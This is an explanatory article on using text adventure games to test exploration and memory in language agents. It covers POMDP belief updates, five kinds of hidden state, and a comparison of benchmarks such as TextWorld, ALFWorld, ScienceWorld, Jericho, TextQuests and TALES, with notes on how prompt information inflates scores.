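# Text-based games as tests of exploration under partial observability in language agents

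## What a text game is and what it hides from the player

A text game is a simulated world described in words, in which the player acts by typing short commands. The program describes the player's location, the player types a command such as `go north` or `open drawer`, and the program prints the result. Researchers use these games to test language agents, which are programs in which a language model picks the commands. The games are useful for this because they describe only what is near the player. Distant rooms, the insides of cupboards and most of the rules stay hidden until the player acts to reveal them, so a run of play can show whether an agent discovers facts, remembers them and acts on them.

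The part of the program that interprets a typed command is the parser. It either carries the command out or rejects it with a message. Many games also keep a score, which rises when the player achieves something. A small invented game might begin like this:

| Command | What the game prints | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Hall. A desk with a drawer stands against the wall. Doorways lead north and east. | 0 |
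| `inspect drawer` | I don't know the word "inspect". | 0 |
| `examine drawer` | The drawer is closed. | 0 |
| `go north` | Kitchen. There is a cupboard here. Stairs lead down. | 0 |
| `go down` | It is pitch dark. You can't see a thing. | 0 |

After four commands the player has no points, but does know a little about the house and a little about the parser.

### From Zork to research

The first well-known text game was *Colossal Cave Adventure* (1976), which took commands of one or two words. Four people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted a parser that could handle longer sentences, and in 1977 they released *Zork*, in which the player searches the ruins of an underground empire for treasure. Three of them, with some colleagues, founded Infocom, which adapted the game for home computers in three parts. Together these sold more than 680,000 copies through 1986. Graphical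 games then took over the market. Hobbyists kept writing text games, usually called interactive fiction, and hold annual competitions for them, as *Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent* (2017) notes.

Artificial intelligence researchers were slow to take up text games. Amir and Doyle proposed them as a challenge for robotics research in 2002. Two years later, Hlubocky and Amir described an agent in *Knowledge-Gathering Agents in Adventure Games* that could keep track of a small game world but could not yet decide what to do there. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) dates wider interest to 2015. That year, in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015) trained a neural network to play by reinforcement learning, which uses repeated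 play with rewards from the game as feedback. Research toolkits followed in 2018 and 2019. Language models have since become the main players, but the games remain difficult for them. When Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, gave agents 100 commands in each of 54 human-written games, even the strongest earned less than 25% of the available points.

### A house with a key in it

The invented game above has four rooms. The hall has a desk with a drawer. The kitchen, north of the hall, has a cupboard. The bedroom, east of the hall, has a wardrobe and a lamp on the bed. The cellar, below the kitchen, is too dark to search without the lamp and contains a locked chest with a silver coin inside. The drawer, cupboard and wardrobe are closed, and one of them holds the key to the chest. The player earns points only by taking the coin, which is worth 10.

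If the key is in the wardrobe, a player who knew everything could finish in eleven commands: go east, take the lamp, open the wardrobe, take the key, go west, go north, turn on the lamp, go down, unlock the chest, open it, take the coin. The first ten leave the score at zero. Most text games have a similar ratio, roughly one reward for every 10 to 20 commands of perfect play, according to *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), a paper that introduces a generator of text games.

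A real player starts with none of this knowledge. Hidden state is everything about the world that the agent has not yet observed. Partial observability means that each observation reveals only part of the world's true state.

### The game as a POMDP

The standard mathematical model of acting under partial observability is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent always knows the present state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the harder case, in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state and on its last action. The model has six elements, and each has a counterpart in the house.

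| Element | Meaning | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | every complete arrangement the world can be in | where the player, lamp, key and coin are; what is open, lit or locked |
| Actions, A | what the agent can do | the commands it can type |
| Transitions, T(s, a, s′) | probability that action a turns state s into state s′ | `go north` in the hall puts the player in the kitchen with probability 1 |
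| Reward, R(s, a) | points for taking action a in state s | 10 for taking the coin, otherwise 0 |
| Observations, Ω | everything the agent might perceive | the texts the game can print |
| Observation function, O(s′, a, o) | probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′ | after `open drawer`, the text "The drawer is empty" has probability 1 if the key is elsewhere |

The agent aims to maximize the expected total of its rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

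Most text games are nearly deterministic, so the probabilities in T are mostly ones and zeros. Côté and colleagues give one exception, a climb that succeeds three times in four and otherwise drops the player into an earlier room. *AgentOdyssey* (2026), which generates long text games for language agents, still uses the same six elements. Its state consists of a graph of places, the objects and characters in them, and a clock that advances ten minutes per command.

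### Why the latest observation is not enough

Suppose the player is in the cellar with the lamp on, and the game prints that the chest is locked. If the key is in the player's pocket, the right command is `unlock chest`. If the player saw the key in the bedroom wardrobe and left it there, the right move is to go back upstairs. If the player has never found the key, the right move is to search whatever is still closed. The game prints the same text in all three cases, which differ only in what happened earlier.

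Some games also randomly vary their descriptions of the same state, as *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (2018) points out, so new wording need not mean that anything has changed. An agent that chooses each command from the latest text alone cannot correct for either problem, and it will do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

What the agent needs from the past is a belief state: the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, given all it has observed and done. Say the player has seen the three containers, has worked out that one of them holds the key, and has no reason to favour any. The belief about the key is then 1/3 for the drawer, 1/3 for the cupboard and 1/3 for the wardrobe. The player opens the drawer and finds it empty. Kaelbling and colleagues give the rule for revising a belief b after action a and observation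 o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum adjusts the old probabilities for the effect of the action. Opening a drawer does not move the key, so all three probabilities stay at 1/3. The factor O then multiplies each by the chance of seeing an empty drawer in that state, which is 0 if the key is in the drawer and 1 if it is elsewhere. The results are 0, 1/3 and 1/3. Their total, 2/3, is the probability of the observation, and dividing by it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/2. If the player then finds the cupboard empty too, the probability that the key is in the wardrobe becomes 1, although the player has not looked inside it.

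When actions are unreliable, an agent's belief about where it is can keep changing without becoming certain. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor of four squares, where the third square is the goal and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. The agent starts by assigning a probability of 1/3 to each of the three identical squares. If it tries to move east and doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the same thing happens again, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

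A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the history that matters for the next choice, so an agent that had one could discard the transcript. But a game of realistic size has too many possible states for anyone to write a belief state out in full. Hlubocky and Amir put the number of states in a game with 100 rooms and 100 objects at 2 to the power of 10,000. They appear to count every combination of true and false for 10,000 statements of the form "this object is in this room", including impossible combinations that put one lamp in six rooms. Even with each object in exactly one room, there are 100¹⁰⁰ arrangements. Their agent instead kept a compact set of logical sentences. After it tried a locked tree trunk and picked up a gold key, those sentences recorded that the trunk was locked and that the agent was carrying the key.

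A language agent usually has the message history and, as Cui and colleagues observe, must reconstruct the current state from it. Few language agents compute probabilities, but the belief state is still useful to evaluators because it defines what an agent with perfect memory and inference would believe at each step. An agent that goes back to the empty drawer to look for the key falls short of that standard, whatever its score.

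### What it is worth to open a drawer

Opening the drawer leaves the score at zero whether or not the key is inside. An agent that judged commands by their immediate points would have no reason to open the drawer rather than walk in circles.

The command's value shows up later. Suppose the agent has a step budget, which is the maximum number of commands it can issue in a run, and that after the lamp, the walking and the chest it has enough commands left to open k of the three containers. The chance of finding the key is k/3, and the expected final score is 10k/3, which gives 0 points for opening no containers, 3.3 for one, 6.7 for two and 10 for all three. Each opening therefore adds a third of the coin's value to the score expected at the start.

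Opening an empty drawer helps an agent rule out that location, provided that it remembers the result. An agent that updates its belief after each opening needs one, two or three openings with equal probability, so two on average. An agent that forgot every result and chose among the three containers at random each time would need three on average.

Opening a container yields information and also puts the key within reach. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, one action provides only information. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward gives 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. Listening gives −1, changes nothing in the world, and lets the agent hear a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one growl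 from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and opening the right-hand door still has a negative expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl from the left raises the probability to about 0.97 and the expected reward to about +6.7. Over a long horizon, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other.

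Gathering information is worthwhile only while its value outweighs the effort of getting it. An agent that wants only the coin has no reason to open the remaining containers once it has found the key.

### Five kinds of hidden state

The position of a key is an easy kind of hidden fact because the player knows the possibilities, but many other hidden facts in a text game are harder to work out. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures how much of an environment an agent uncovers. The discoverable facts it counts include reachable locations, important objects, functional states, possible uses of things and constraints specific to the environment. For text games, it helps to sort hidden state into five kinds, by what the player has to do to discover it.

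| Kind | In the house | How the player finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The map | the kitchen stairs lead to a cellar | by going there |
| Contents of places | which container holds the key | by opening and searching |
| Latent properties | the chest is locked; a stove, if there were one, might be hot | by trying to use the thing |
| Rules and accepted commands | darkness hides everything in a room; the parser knows `examine` but not `inspect` | by experiment, and from rejection messages |
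| Causal links between distant places | the lamp in the bedroom makes the cellar searchable | by connecting observations made far apart |

In a text game, going north and then south may not return the player to the starting room. *Zork*, for example, has a trapdoor that locks behind whoever goes through it. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) reproduces the passage in which this trapdoor appears in the living room's description only after the player moves a rug. A player drawing a map therefore has to check after each move whether it succeeded and whether the place is new, and can't assume that the visible exits are the only ones.

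Text games often hide contents and latent properties in layers, so the player has to uncover one before discovering the next. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (Jansen, 2021) quotes another passage from *Zork* in which the player moves a pile of leaves in a forest clearing and uncovers a grating, then tries to open it and finds it locked. The lock suggests that there is a key, but the player can't learn anything about it in the clearing.

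Players don't know which commands will work. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word strings. In *Interactive Fiction Games*, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) estimate that a parser might accept 100 million of them, and that perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. Players manage by relying on common sense. A person who finds a locked chest assumes that there is a key somewhere and that the chest is worth opening, and plans to come back.

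Unknown rules also make it harder to revise beliefs mathematically. The formula uses T and O, so an agent can apply it only if it already knows how the world works. Hlubocky and Amir had to specify the effects of every action by hand for their agent. The usual theoretical solution is to treat the unknown rule as part of the state, so that "this chest opens with a key" and "this chest opens with a lever" become two possible worlds, each with a probability. This is correct, but it makes an already unmanageable state space even larger.

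*DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 small games whose rules the player has to work out, shows how much can depend on the rules alone. Google's Gemini won 18 of the games without being told the rules and 69 when given them in concise plain language. At least one person had beaten each game on the first attempt, so the rules could be discovered. The observations in these games are short strings of characters, not prose, and most of the games offer fewer than ten actions, so common sense is little help. Not knowing the rules is probably less of a handicap in a game set in a house full of keys and cupboards.

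Causal links are the easiest kind of hidden information to miss, because no single observation contains one. A switch may have no visible effect in its own room and still be essential to finishing the game. One room in *Zork* is so loud that the player can do almost nothing in it, and one remedy is to empty a dam elsewhere. Osborne and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent reaches a dark place without a lantern and has to backtrack. The trip back gets longer the further the agent has gone.

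### Exploration and exploitation

Exploration is acting to learn about hidden state, while exploitation is using what is already known to gain reward. In the house, opening the drawer is exploration, and walking to the chest once the key and lamp are in hand is exploitation.

Whether a command counts as exploration depends on what the agent knew when it issued it, so exploration is hard to identify from a list of commands alone. `Go down` is exploration for a player who has never seen the cellar, but exploitation for one who is carrying the key to the chest down there. The POMDP model does not distinguish between acting to learn and acting to change the world, because in general every action does both.

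Researchers also now use the word "exploration" in a different setting. The reinforcement-learning agent of Narasimhan and colleagues explored by issuing a random command with some small probability, over many restarts of the same game. An agent trained this way can learn from earlier episodes that the key is in the wardrobe and never search for it again. A language agent playing the game for the first time has to find the key within that run, and random commands are a poor way to do it. Côté and colleagues argue that text games need directed exploration, in which the player deliberately collects information that may only become useful much later.

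Agents do not reliably do this by themselves. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) finds that agents optimised to complete a task in few steps often leave the details of their environment undiscovered. This can be a sensible way to complete the task. An agent that finds the key in the first container it opens will take the coin, score 10 out of 10, and never learn what was in the other two containers.

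## Choosing a game world

The house with the locked chest is small enough to work through on paper, but a test needs a game that runs. The games researchers use differ in what they hide from the agent, how long they take and how much the agent can learn from a mistake. Before comparing them, an evaluator should check that text is the right medium.

### The case for text

The main reason to use a text game is that the program holds the complete state of the world, so an evaluator can check what an agent did against what was true at the time. Jericho, Hausknecht and colleagues' toolkit for connecting agents to human-written games, reads this state from the game's memory as an object tree, in which each object's parent is the place or thing that holds it. In the house, the player's parent is the hall at the start, and the lamp's parent is the player after `take lamp`. An evaluator who reads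 the tree after every command knows where the agent is and what it is carrying. The evaluator can also almost always tell whether the last command changed anything, but games keep a few facts outside the tree. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) modifies the games' source code to get a more complete tree, which also lists every room and the links between them.

Text games are also fairly cheap to run, since they need no browser or graphics processor. Cui and colleagues estimate that their more than 47,000 runs cost about $20,000 in model fees at list prices, not counting the computers they used for open models.

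Text game simulators can be slow. *TextWorldExpress* (Jansen and Côté, 2022) timed several of them on a single processor thread. TextWorld ran 300 commands per second, ScienceWorld 20 and Jericho 1, while AI2-THOR, a 3D household simulator running on a graphics processor, ran 30. Much of the delay comes from producing the admissible actions, the commands that would work at the current step. Jericho finds them by saving the game, trying every combination of verb and objects to see which ones change the world, and restoring the saved game after each try. An evaluator who doesn't need the list can skip this work. Speed matters most in reinforcement learning, which can take millions of commands. When a language model is playing, it is usually slower than the simulator.

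Commands in a text game are short phrases of ordinary language. A player can type `open door` without having to control the movements of walking to the door, gripping the handle and turning it. Côté and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets researchers study planning separately from movement. The text format also allows models without vision to play.

Cui and colleagues also argue that text games make failures easier to diagnose. Many tests of language agents make the agent write code or fill in a tool schema, a fixed form that specifies which function to call and with what values. An agent that fails such a test may have planned poorly or misunderstood the form, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. A text game removes the need for code or a schema, since the agent reads prose and answers with a phrase.

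Plain text makes interface failures less likely, but evaluators still have to check for them. Cui and colleagues found that several Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 often failed to stop after one command when they played in plain text. The models wrote the game's reply themselves, then their next command, and continued to an invented ending, which they later treated as fact. In an audit of runs by Claude Opus 4.8, this happened in 478 of 1,100 responses and cut the model's average score from 38.9% to 5.3%. Cui and colleagues solved the problem by giving these models a tool for submitting commands, although plain text was supposed to make that kind of interface unnecessary.

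### What the narrator has already done

A more serious objection is that the game's author has already interpreted the scene for the player. A robot in a kitchen has to work out which patches of colour in an image are cupboards, while a player in a text game reads that there is a cupboard. The author wrote the POMDP's observation function, which determines which facts the player receives.

In ALFWorld, a set of household text games, the narrator spares the agent from having to notice furniture, judge its distance or steer around it. In the version that *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses, the opening text lists the furniture in the room by name and number ("a armchair 1, a coffeetable 1"), and the agent's instructions list the ten kinds of command it can use.

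Text-based games do not test perception or motor control, so a high score is no evidence that the agent could find a key in a real house. Their descriptions also give the agent clues, since a writer who mentions a loose floorboard probably has a reason. Game designers can weaken these clues by adding irrelevant objects, as Jansen and Côté do by placing ingredients that the recipe does not call for around a house.

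Other parts of the problem remain even with a narrator. The player still has to decide whether to open a closed drawer and remember what was inside. One early experiment tested whether skill at this carries over to a world of images and movement.

### From text to a visual simulator

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents each of its household scenes both as a text game and as a 3D scene from ALFRED, a benchmark in which an agent sees images and acts through small movements such as turning left or stepping ahead. There are six types of task, such as putting a clean apple in the fridge or examining an object under a lamp. Every task begins with finding something, often by opening drawers and cabinets.

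The agent was a neural network that learned in the text games by imitating a rule-based expert. Shridhar and colleagues then moved it to the 3D scenes without further training and added two components. An object detector turned each image into a sentence listing what was visible, in the text game's style. A controller turned each text command into a series of movements, using a ready-made map of the furniture's locations. For comparison, they also ran the agent with perfect object detection and with a controller that teleported it between locations. The table gives the share of tasks completed by agents trained on all six types.

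| Where the agent played | Rooms seen in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| 3D scenes, perfect detection and movement | 37% | 26% |
| 3D scenes, actual detector and route planner | 19% | 10% |

In new rooms, success fell by 9 points with perfect detection and movement, and by another 16 with the actual components. Shridhar and colleagues trace part of the first loss to physical facts that the text leaves out. For example, a player can put a large pot in a microwave in the text game but not in the simulator. The team also trained eight agents from different random starting points and kept whichever did best in the text games, so the text scores are probably slightly inflated, which may account for another part of the first loss.

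A second comparison tested whether it is better to train in text or in the 3D scenes. One agent trained for 50,000 episodes in text and another for 50,000 in 3D, and both then took the 3D test with perfect detection and movement. In new rooms, the text-trained agent completed 34.3% of the 134 tasks (about 46) and the 3D-trained agent 23.1% (about 31). In familiar rooms, the text-trained agent completed 27.1% and the 3D-trained agent 33.6%. These are peak scores, so they are not comparable with those in the table. Shridhar and colleagues conclude that the 3D-trained agent overfitted to the rooms it knew. Training in text was about seven times faster.

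The experiment shows that search habits learned in text, such as going through the kitchen drawers to look for a knife, are of some use in a visual world if other components handle the seeing and moving. It is much weaker evidence that text games are good tests of exploration. Establishing that would require testing many different agents in both worlds to see whether those that explore better in text also explore better elsewhere. Shridhar and colleagues tested close variants of a single design, a small network trained on 3,553 household tasks, which is very different from a language model playing a game for the first time. The 3D test also did not require the agent to discover the layout of the room, because the controller already had a map of the furniture.

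A text-game score is good evidence of how well an agent searches, remembers and plans in a world described in text. The further the agent's intended use is from this kind of task, the more an evaluator needs a second test with images or real equipment.

### Comparing the available worlds

TALES, a suite by Cui and colleagues, draws 122 tasks from five sources. Its table of properties is convenient for comparing them.

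| Source | Tasks in TALES | Average solution, in commands | Explains errors | Has dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 13.7 | yes | yes |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33.1 | yes | yes |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | no | no |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 | yes | yes |
| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 | yes | yes |

The solution length is the number of commands in a walkthrough, a written sequence of commands that solves the game. The writer of a walkthrough knows where everything is, so the count excludes the commands needed for searching, as it did in the eleven-command solution to the house.

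Two of the averages are misleading. The 87 for Jericho appears to come from counting every solution longer than 100 commands as 100, the step budget Cui and colleagues used. Hausknecht and colleagues list solutions of 17 to 1,264 commands. For the 54 games in TALES, their figures average about 239, and 35 of the games need more than 100. Capping each solution at 100 lowers the average to 87.

The average for TextWorldExpress is high for a different reason. Nine of its 16 tasks are versions of Simon Says, in which the agent repeats a list of 10, 50 or 100 commands. These nine account for 480 of the roughly 529 commands in all the solutions, leaving about seven for each of the other tasks. Simon Says has nothing to explore, and Cui and colleagues include it to check that an agent can follow instructions over many turns.

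Error messages that explain why a command failed matter because the player can learn something about the world or the parser from them. If a game gives the same reply to every failure, the player cannot tell whether the wording or the action itself was wrong.

A dead end is a state from which the player can no longer complete the task without restarting or returning to a saved position. Dead ends make exploration risky, so an agent has to consider whether an experiment might destroy something it will need. In games without them, an experiment uses up only a command.

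### TextWorld and TextWorldExpress

TextWorld, a game generator by Côté and colleagues, first lays out a map by a random walk over a grid. The user sets the number of rooms, the size of the grid and whether rooms have doors between them. A smaller grid gives a more compact map with more loops. The program then spreads objects evenly across the rooms. It can put portable ones on the floor, on a surface, inside a container or in the player's hands.

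The game stores the world as a list of facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge" and "the fridge is closed". Each action is a rule that requires certain facts, removes some and adds others. For example, the player can open a container only if it is closed and in the same room as the player. Opening it replaces the fact that it is closed with the fact that it is open.

TextWorld uses the same rules to create a quest, the series of actions that wins the game. It can work backwards from the goal. Suppose the goal is to eat an apple:

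1. The player must have the apple before eating it, so the program puts the player in the kitchen with an apple in hand.
2. The apple must have come from somewhere, so the program creates a fridge and puts the apple inside.
3. The program closes the fridge, and the result is the starting position.

The player's solution reverses these steps: open the fridge, take the apple, eat it. Each action makes the next one possible, so the game can always be won from its starting position. The generator discards sequences that return to an earlier state.

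Finally, a grammar turns the facts into sentences. The user can choose whether the opening instructions list every action in the quest, mention only the last one, or leave the player to work out the goal. The user can also remove partial observability by having the game print the full state, and so compare the same agent on the same game with and without hidden facts.

TextWorld mainly tests whether an agent can discover the map, what each place contains, and simple hidden properties such as locks. Its rules follow common sense, so the agent has little to learn about them. Its causal links are easy to spot because the generator gives a key the same adjective as whatever it opens, so a silver key would open a silver chest. *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022) notes that people often find the solutions very easy or even obvious.

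The ten TextWorld games in TALES are cooking games in which the player finds a recipe, collects the ingredients and prepares them as directed. The easiest has one room and one ingredient, and the hardest has twelve rooms and three ingredients. The player can reach a dead end because some actions are irreversible. For example, eating food removes it permanently.

TextWorldExpress, by Jansen and Côté, reimplements several such games to run faster. In their example of a cooking game, the recipe in the kitchen cookbook requires a diced and fried purple potato and a roasted yellow pepper. The knife is in a closed drawer and both vegetables are in the garden. The solution takes twelve commands. A player who leaves the kitchen without reading the cookbook won't know which vegetables to pick. The player also has to use the right appliance for each step, frying on the stove and roasting in the oven.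 Some mistakes can't be undone, so a player who slices a carrot when the recipe requires it chopped has failed the task.

Other games in the collection isolate a single skill. In Coin Collector, the player must find one coin in a set of rooms. In TextWorld Commonsense, the player must put household objects where they belong, such as a dirty dish in the dishwasher. The game never provides the correct locations, so the task depends heavily on background knowledge.

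TextWorldExpress creates maps of up to eleven rooms, with rules about which rooms are likely to adjoin. A pantry tends to connect to a kitchen and never connects to a bedroom, so a player can use common sense to guess where to look. The random seed determines the whole game, so an evaluator can reproduce a game exactly or produce thousands of new ones by changing the seed. TextWorldExpress is fast, but its parser is stricter than TextWorld's. According to Cui and colleagues, it does not accept near-equivalents of a command as TextWorld's does, and the `help` command only repeats the objective.

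### ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

ALFWorld leaves the player much less to discover than the other worlds do. The opening text lists every piece of furniture the player can go to, and `go to` takes the player straight there, so there is no map to work out. The player mainly has to find which drawer, cabinet or shelf holds the object. After that, only a short routine remains, such as heating the object in the microwave and putting it on a table. A solution takes about six commands, and no action makes the task impossible.

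The difficulty comes from uninformative error messages. Every failed command gets the reply "Nothing happens". A player who types `open drawer 1` and reads this cannot tell whether the wording was wrong, the drawer was out of reach or it was already open. The reply is about equally likely in all three cases, so it should change the player's beliefs about which one is true very little.

Shridhar and colleagues saw the effect in their agent, which tended to repeat a failed command indefinitely. When they let it try alternative wordings after a failure, its success in the text games rose from 19% to 40% in familiar rooms and from 22% to 37% in new ones. An agent that does badly in ALFWorld may therefore be searching well but phrasing its commands badly. If the instructions list the commands, as many setups do, the game tests little besides searching through containers.

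ScienceWorld is the best of these worlds for latent properties. Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) designed it around an elementary-school science curriculum. It has ten connected locations, including a kitchen and a workshop, and up to 200 types of object. At any step there are about 200,000 combinations of actions and objects, though few make sense.

In one task, the player must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The player finds the fork in the kitchen, carries it to the workshop, and connects it into a circuit with a battery, wires and a light bulb. The player then puts the fork in a blue box if the bulb lights up, or in a green box if it doesn't. A model trained on text about metals could guess the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that models easily recall the conductivity of a known material but struggle to design an experiment for an unknown one. A task with an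 unknown material is therefore a much better test of exploration, because the player can't infer the answer from a description of the object.

The simulator tracks temperature, electricity, simple chemistry, friction and the growth of living things. Some of these processes run whether or not the player does anything. Heat passes between objects in the same container, and a plant without water dies. A hot object left in a wooden cupboard can set it alight and warm the rest of the kitchen. The player's actions can therefore have unintended effects. They can also lead to dead ends, as when the player burns the substance that the task is about and it turns to ash. Cui and colleagues note that the player can restart a task on command, which makes such accidents recoverable, although the commands already used are lost.

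ScienceWorld also lets players reach the same result in many ways. A player can melt ice on a stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on the counter, and the simulator checks only whether the ice has melted. Wang and colleagues provide 30 tasks with 7,200 variations, which change the important objects, the player's starting point and some of the furnishings. They don't list room layout among these changes, so an agent trained on some variations may already know the map when it starts another. TALES uses one variation of each task.

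### Jericho and TextQuests

Jericho's games were made to entertain people, so they follow no common design. *9:05* takes 22 commands to finish, while *Anchorhead*, a horror story, takes 531. In one *Anchorhead* puzzle, the player must stack rubbish bins against a building to reach a second-floor window, and the game can give hints long before the player needs them.

These games test all five kinds of hidden state. Many have large maps with one-way passages and dark areas. Many limit how much the player can carry, so the player has to judge which objects will matter before knowing what they are for. Some require conversations with characters. In the *Enchanter* trilogy, the player has to learn during play what spells such as "frotz" and "rezrov" do. Some games include chance events, but Jericho lets an evaluator fix the random seed.

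Jericho's parsers usually explain errors, but each game has its own vocabulary and messages, so what an agent learns about one parser may not apply to the next. The games also have dead ends, and taking too long can hurt the player's progress. Côté and colleagues mention a game in which a rising tide blocks the way. The world may change while an agent explores such a game slowly and thoroughly.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a more uniform set of human-written games, made up of 25 Infocom titles. They include the three *Zork* games, *Trinity*, *Planetfall* and several detective stories, and some can take a person more than 30 hours. Hausknecht and colleagues give solution lengths for 18 of the 25 games, which range from 184 to 610 commands and average 325. Seventeen of the games are also in TALES, so good results on both suites are not independent evidence.

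Phan and colleagues made two changes that affect what the games test. Infocom sold many of its games with printed extras containing information that players needed for the puzzles. TextQuests gives the agent this text at the start, which makes the games solvable but means the agent doesn't have to discover some of the necessary facts through play. It also saves the game after every command and lets the agent return to any earlier point with a `restore` command, so an agent that breaks something essential can undo the mistake.

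Restoring a game in TextQuests resets the world but not the agent's history. The agent can open a dangerous door, see what is behind it, then restore the game and use what it learned. Many people played this way, and Phan and colleagues found that the models they compared made more progress when they could restore the game. However, this ability makes TextQuests a poor choice for testing whether an agent explores cautiously.

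### Which world to use

The table matches the worlds to the five kinds of hidden state.

| World | Map | Contents | Latent properties | Rules and commands | Distant causal links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | yes | yes | mainly locks | mostly common sense | few, with clues in the names |
| TextWorldExpress | yes, up to 11 rooms | yes | few | strict wording, uses of appliances | recipe and ingredients |
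| ALFWorld | no | yes | few | mainly wording | no |
| ScienceWorld | yes, 10 locations | yes | many | physical processes | some |
| Jericho and TextQuests | yes, often irregular | yes | yes | different in each game | yes, often far apart |

Generated worlds are the best choice when the evaluator needs control. To test whether an agent gets lost in larger houses, an evaluator can generate games with 3, 6 and 11 rooms and keep the number of ingredients the same. Human-written games differ in size, puzzles and vocabulary all at once. Generated worlds can also provide games that no agent has seen before, but this requires new seeds because the games in TALES are fixed and public. A new seed changes only the map, the objects and their positions. The rules stay the same, so an agent with experience of TextWorld cooking games already knows most of how they work.

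Human-written games are better for testing whether an agent can keep exploring over hundreds of commands and solve puzzles that follow no template. But solutions to many of them are on the web and probably in the models' training data. They are also expensive to run on an agent that can't manage simpler tasks. Cui and colleagues recommend starting with Simon Says, then using the generated worlds, and leaving Jericho for last.

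Of these options, only a custom world can offer new rules as well as new maps. Jansen and Côté estimate that adding a game to TextWorldExpress takes about a day of programming. The author then has to establish that the game is fair, which a generator like TextWorld does automatically. One way is to check that a person can win it on a first attempt, as with the games in *DiG-bench*. The change from an existing game can be small. In the house, the author could replace the lock on the cellar chest with a mechanism worked by the bedroom lamp, and leave the key in the wardrobe as a distraction. An agent that relied on common sense would find the key, carry it to the cellar and try it on the chest. Its actions after that failed would show whether it could discover an unexpected rule.

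## Setting what the agent is told and how long it plays

An agent doesn't have to discover facts it is given in the prompt. Suppose an agent in the house has enough commands left to open only one container before dealing with the chest. Without knowing where the key is, it finds the key one time in three and scores 3.3 points on average. If it is told in the prompt that the key is in the wardrobe, the same agent can score 10 every time, even though it is no better at searching.

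Prompts usually contain what looks like routine guidance, such as the commands the game accepts or the maximum score, but this can make a game easier. The harness, the software that passes observations to the model and sends its commands to the game, can also help, for example by saving the game after every command. Two scores on the same game are comparable only if the agents had the same help.

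The TALES prompt is a sensible starting point. The agent is told to finish the game with the highest score, to answer with a single short phrase such as `get lamp`, and that it can try the `help` command if it gets stuck. Cui and colleagues divide any extra information that helps the agent into privileged information, which a player could never get inside the game, and domain information, which a player could get by exploring.

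### Admissible actions

The list of admissible actions is privileged information, because the simulator computes it and ordinary players cannot see it. If the list in the cellar includes `unlock chest with key`, the agent learns that the chest is locked and that the key it is carrying fits. In the living room in *Zork*, seeing `move rug` on the list draws the agent's attention to the rug, which covers the trapdoor.

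Jericho's list can also limit an agent's exploration. It contains only commands that change the world, so an agent that has to choose from it can't use most commands that just reveal information, such as `examine desk`.

Hausknecht and colleagues call aids like this handicaps. Jericho's other handicaps are the game's vocabulary and command templates (patterns such as "put _ in _"), the object tree, a fixed random seed, and the ability to save and reload. Early reinforcement-learning agents needed handicaps because they started out knowing almost no English and learned only from reward. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that a random four-word string has about one chance in 2.4 billion of changing anything in the game, so an agent typing such strings would almost never score a point and would have nothing to learn from. They put the odds at one in a million for strings that fit the parser's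 patterns, whereas every action on the list has an effect.

Strong language models usually write commands that the game's parser accepts. When Cui and colleagues analysed Jericho runs by some of the best models, the parser rejected 9.7% of commands from models that answered directly and 6.9% from models that reasoned first. Giving such models a list of valid commands removes part of the test to prevent an error they rarely make.

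### Templates and rules

Smaller models have more to gain from the information in the prompt. Cui and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the ten TextWorld cooking games with different kinds of prompt information taken from four other projects: the benchmarks BALROG and AgentBoard, an exploration method called Intelligent Go-Explore, and verl-agent, a toolkit for training agents. BALROG, for instance, supplies a description of the valid actions and game-specific instructions at every step, according to Epoch AI's page on *BALROG*.

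| Information as in | Admissible actions | Command templates | Rules of the world | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALES | no | no | no | 18% |
| BALROG | no | yes | yes | 28% |
| Intelligent Go-Explore | no | yes | yes | 28% |
| AgentBoard | no | yes | no | 32% |
| verl-agent | yes | no | no | 39% |

Giving the agent the list of admissible actions more than doubled its score. Giving it only the templates added 14 points, which is surprising because it could have got them by typing `help`, as the TALES prompt suggests. Most of that gain probably arises because the agent doesn't type `help` or doesn't use what it reads.

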